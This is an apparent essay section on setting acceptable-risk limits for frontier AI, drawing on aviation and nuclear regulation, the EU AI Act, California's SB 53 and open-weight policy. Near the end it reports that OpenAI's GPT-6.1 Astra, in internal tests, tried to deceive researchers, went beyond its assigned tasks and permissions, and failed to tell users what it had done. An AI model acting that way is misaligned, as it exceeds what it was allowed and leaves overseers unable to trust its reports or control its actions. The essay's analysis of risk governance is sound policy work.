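Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He exaggerates, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. But that process could fail,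 and Le Pogam's worry about incumbents writing the rules remains. Freedom Bunker also notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so restraint at two companies had not stopped a third.

Lifland criticised the plan for doing too little. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a slowdown agreement with China. If China refused, American development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose large benefits.

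The two also differ over how long the proposed measures would delay AI progress. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continues. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both figures are medians from an uncertain model, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Whether the shorter delays are worthwhile depends on what the reassigned staff can fix during them, which neither side has measured.

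## How governments and developers set limits on acceptable risk

A government can decide how much risk from foundation models it will tolerate and hold back only the models, or the functions of a model, that exceed the limit. This is more targeted than slowing down the whole field. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

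American aircraft makers follow Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that requires failures to be rarer the worse their effects would be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a limit from the 1988 version of the guidance of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. If one type of aircraft flew 10 million hours a year, a failure at that limit would happen about once a century.

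The same limit of one catastrophe per billion uses would be far too loose for a foundation model. If people used the model a billion times a week, the limit would allow about one catastrophe a week.

The FAA began assigning probabilities to failures in 1982, as aircraft gained more systems whose failure could cause a crash. It intends the numbers to supplement engineers' judgement, not replace it. Another rule requires no knowledge of probabilities. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

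The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets safety goals for reactors relative to the other risks people face. For someone living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents kill five in every 10,000 people a year, for example, the limit for reactor accidents is five in 10 million. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. The goals are not binding, but they have influenced which safety measures the NRC requires.

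British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this vague and say it can stifle innovation.

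### Limits for accidents with many victims

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between 1,000 people dying separately and 1,000 dying together. Many regulators therefore add a limit for large accidents, drawn as a curve that plots the yearly frequency they tolerate, F, against the number of deaths, N. On the simplest F/N curve, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely, so the tolerated number of expected deaths stays the same. With a steeper curve, regulators tolerate fewer expected deaths from larger accidents.

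Countries and industries set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

These rules give very different answers in the licensing example. Many regulators cap each person's yearly risk of death at one in a million. The catastrophe would kill one person in 800, so this cap would allow a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1 in 1,250. Extending the British limit along the simplest curve, from 1,000 deaths to 10 million, would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 10 billion. The marginal risk in the invented pathogen scenario, 4 in 10,000 a year, is below the first limit but 4 million times the second.

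Neither limit accounts for the lives the model saves. A model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe would exceed the curve's limit by a factor of 10,000. Each year, rejecting it would prevent an expected ten deaths but give up the 20,000 lives it would save. Extending the curve this way is also questionable, because regulators drew it for one country's freight, not for a product used worldwide.

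### What carries over to AI

Regulators have seldom derived their limits from costs and benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, and some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Shipping regulators did consider benefits. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can help millions of people without earning its developer much.

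A numerical risk limit copied from another industry therefore has little authority. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI safety frameworks for leaving the question "How safe is safe enough?" unanswered. It draws on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who noted that the risk people accept cannot be separated from how they perceive it.

Regulators' methods for assessing risk are more useful than their numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration assesses a medical device using the chance that it malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. A health regulator could assess an AI clinical assistant in the same way, since both chances are large enough to measure.

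Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe suits catastrophic risks better, because it can be applied without estimating probabilities. A government could require that the failure of any one safeguard not be enough to let a user obtain a weapon. If someone got around a model's refusals, a separate filter should still catch the answer, and a DNA supplier should still check the order.

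Aviation's failure rates are harder to apply to foundation models. Aircraft engineers have long records of how parts fail, and a new aircraft usually resembles earlier ones. The FAA's list of outside events that engineers must consider also includes lightning and birds but excludes sabotage, while the catastrophe in the licensing example would be deliberate.

Limits on separate dangers also need to keep the total risk acceptable. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that AI developers usually judge each risk separately and often don't specify how to judge the total. If 20 models each added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a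 year, each might look acceptable, but together they would add about 1 in 500 a year.

### How laws define the harm

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. For foundation models, it uses the term *systemic risk*, which covers significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

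The amount of computation used to train a model is a very rough guide to its danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues think limits based on computation should serve only to identify models that need a closer look.

The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers set their own levels of acceptable risk and leave a safety margin in case a test misses an ability, a model improves later or a safeguard fails. They may express the risk as a probability distribution, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is also enough, even though the law's definition of risk includes probability.

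The EU AI Act also takes benefits into account. Gasiola and colleagues interpret its risk categories as a balance between a system's possible harms and its purpose. For example, the Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical and safety uses. This reasoning is harder to apply to a foundation model, which has no single purpose.

California's law is more specific about the harm. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the threshold as 100 people, and a later one gives the final figure of 50. The catastrophe in the licensing example would kill 200,000 times that final figure.

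The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The words "single incident" exclude the slow social breakdown that some people fear, however many people it harms.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, with thresholds they choose themselves, and to summarise their risk assessments no later than the day they release a model. They do not have to give a numerical probability or show that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers, although the law's opening findings say that policy should balance AI's benefits against material risks. The law turns formerly voluntary commitments into legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers about five to eight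 companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a narrower test. In October 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that the New York bill, as then proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, this would exclude most of the risks discussed here, since even a 1-in-500 chance of 10 million deaths is not a probable consequence.

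Compared with the rules for reactors, these laws focus much more on which harms count than on how likely a harm is allowed to be. That is understandable because the probabilities are so unreliable, but it leaves developers with the main decision of how much risk is too much.

### Why developers test for capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other means. Nearly all have used *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen needs stronger filters and better protection against theft.

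Developers can test for an ability much more easily than they can estimate a risk. They know what their models can do, but a full risk estimate would also need intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society, and Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold much of it.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger of such harm, and "Critical" if it presents a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 0 per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it doesn't specify how likely the harm is allowed to be or how much risk counts as "meaningful".

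### What a capability threshold leaves out

Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable level of risk first and using it to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. The pathogen scenario shows how. Suppose the government will accept a marginal risk of up to 2 in 10,000 a year. Without the model, four groups try each year and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens if a model gives them different kinds of help:

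| Situation | Chance without model | Chance with model | Marginal risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model doubles success at planning | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Model also doubles success in the laboratory | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | No |
| The same help, but DNA screening halves the chance of getting materials | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
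| Help with planning only, but 40 groups try | 10 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | No |

Based on the first two rows, the government would set the capability threshold at substantial help with laboratory work. But the other two rows show that the right threshold changes when society's defences improve or more people try to cause harm, even if the model stays the same. A developer that looks only at capabilities could impose needless restrictions after defences improve, or miss a serious danger when more people try to cause harm.

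Putting a number on acceptable risk gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk. Regulators could check the estimates themselves. They could also make companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor knows which answer would bring the total below the limit. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them until the methods improve. This seems right, since even a rough estimate can show that a threshold is far too high or low.

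The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. Some companies compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk will be almost ten times as high after 24 releases, although no single step looks alarming. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. SB 53 partly avoids the problem because it excludes dangerous information that is already public only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. A model's dangerous answers therefore still count even if an earlier model gave the same ones.

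### Keeping most of the gains

A developer can often reduce the danger without withholding the whole model. Suppose the developer in the licensing example gives only approved researchers access to advanced help with pathogens. Few clinics need that help, so the restriction sacrifices perhaps 2 per cent of the health benefit, or 400 lives a year. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 25,000, whereas a year's delay would have to lower it by 1 in 500.

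If the total risk is 0.1 per cent and the restriction removes half of it, the restriction saves 5,000 lives in expectation. Even if it lasted ten years, it would lead to only 4,000 deaths. Delaying the model by a year to remove the same amount of risk would not be worthwhile, because the delay would lead to 20,000 deaths. Restricting dangerous functions can therefore be worthwhile even when delaying the whole model is not.

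In a *staged release*, a developer starts with a small group of users and adds more as evidence comes in. The number of lives lost to the delay depends heavily on who gets access first. If a random 1 per cent of users had access for the first three months, about 4,950 of the 5,000 lives the model could save in that time would be lost, but almost none would be lost if clinics went first. The early stages would reveal common faults but probably not a fault that appears once in 100 million uses, and they would reveal little about attackers if only trusted users had access.

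Monitoring works best when the developer decides beforehand how it will respond to a bad result. For example, it could commit to switching off a function if more than a set number of users get past its safeguards in a month. A company that decides only after seeing the result has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. But companies can rewrite their commitments, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

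Outside audits would make it harder to bend these rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the law as passed only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors were involved. Ziosi and colleagues write that assessors need deep access to a model to test it properly, and that a developer which chooses and pays its own assessors may gain influence over them.

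### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI restricted part of one model in September 2026 and shelved another. According to Axios, the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Other customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests but still helps with programming and research, so they kept most of the model's benefits.

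The restriction also hinders defenders, because a hospital looking for flaws in its software needs many of the same abilities as an attacker trying to exploit them. If only large companies get approval, smaller organisations and those in poor countries will have weaker defences. The restriction's success depends on OpenAI choosing its testers well and on other users failing to get around the refusals.

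OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often. But it fell short on staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done.

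OpenAI could make this decision without estimating the chance of catastrophe, because the faults were common enough to appear in tests and would have mattered to ordinary customers too. The lost benefit was also limited, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch over safety, but not that it would do so for a danger too rare to appear in tests.

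Limits on acceptable risk also depend heavily on the company developing the model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards, but OpenAI both set those standards and judged whether the model met them. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the deception, because the law counts deception of a developer as a reportable incident only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

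### Open weights

Most of these measures fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can monitor or recall all the copies. But publishing the weights may bring some of the largest benefits for poorer countries, where clinics can adapt a model and run it without depending on its developer.

Suppose publishing the weights in the licensing example would save 30,000 lives a year instead of 20,000. Suppose also that the model has a dangerous weakness, which people discover after a year. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can then repair the weakness. If it has published the weights, the danger continues for another nine years. Over ten years, publication saves an extra 100,000 lives but adds nine years of risk:

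break-even yearly risk = 100,000 / (9 × 10,000,000) ≈ 1 in 900

Publishing the weights saves more lives in expectation if the weakness creates a yearly risk below 1 in 900. If the risk is higher, the developer should keep them private. In reality, both the old model's benefits and the danger it adds would shrink as newer models appeared.

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open-weight models before restricting them. A federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, studied the question for the White House. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of its report, concludes that models were changing too quickly to tell whether open weights added more risks than benefits. The agency could not say, for example, whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders, or how much they lowered the barriers to making weapons. In a comment the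 agency quotes, Johns Hopkins University urged the government to prepare export controls on open models in case models with dangerous biological abilities made them necessary, but did not ask for the controls immediately.

The decision preserved the government's options for future models but not for those already published, so monitoring works as a precaution only if it gives a warning before developers release dangerous weights.

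Federal policy has since moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked the order behind the study in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights. California has increased scrutiny through SB 53, which allows developers to release the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but requires them to publish safety information when they do.

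Closed models could provide early warning of dangerous abilities in open models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, which suggests that other companies, including some that publish weights, will soon match the best closed models. Governments could test each new closed model for dangerous abilities and use the months before open models catch up to strengthen defences, for example by extending DNA screening. This would help even if a foreign developer ignored requests to withhold its weights.

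A sensible rule would also treat open models differently depending on how capable they are. The benefits measured so far come from models well behind the most capable ones. A government could leave such models open and ask developers to withhold the weights of a much more capable model until outside testers had tried to remove its safeguards and measured what it could then do. Poorer countries would lose little of the benefit demonstrated so far, and they could still use the new model through the developer's service during testing.
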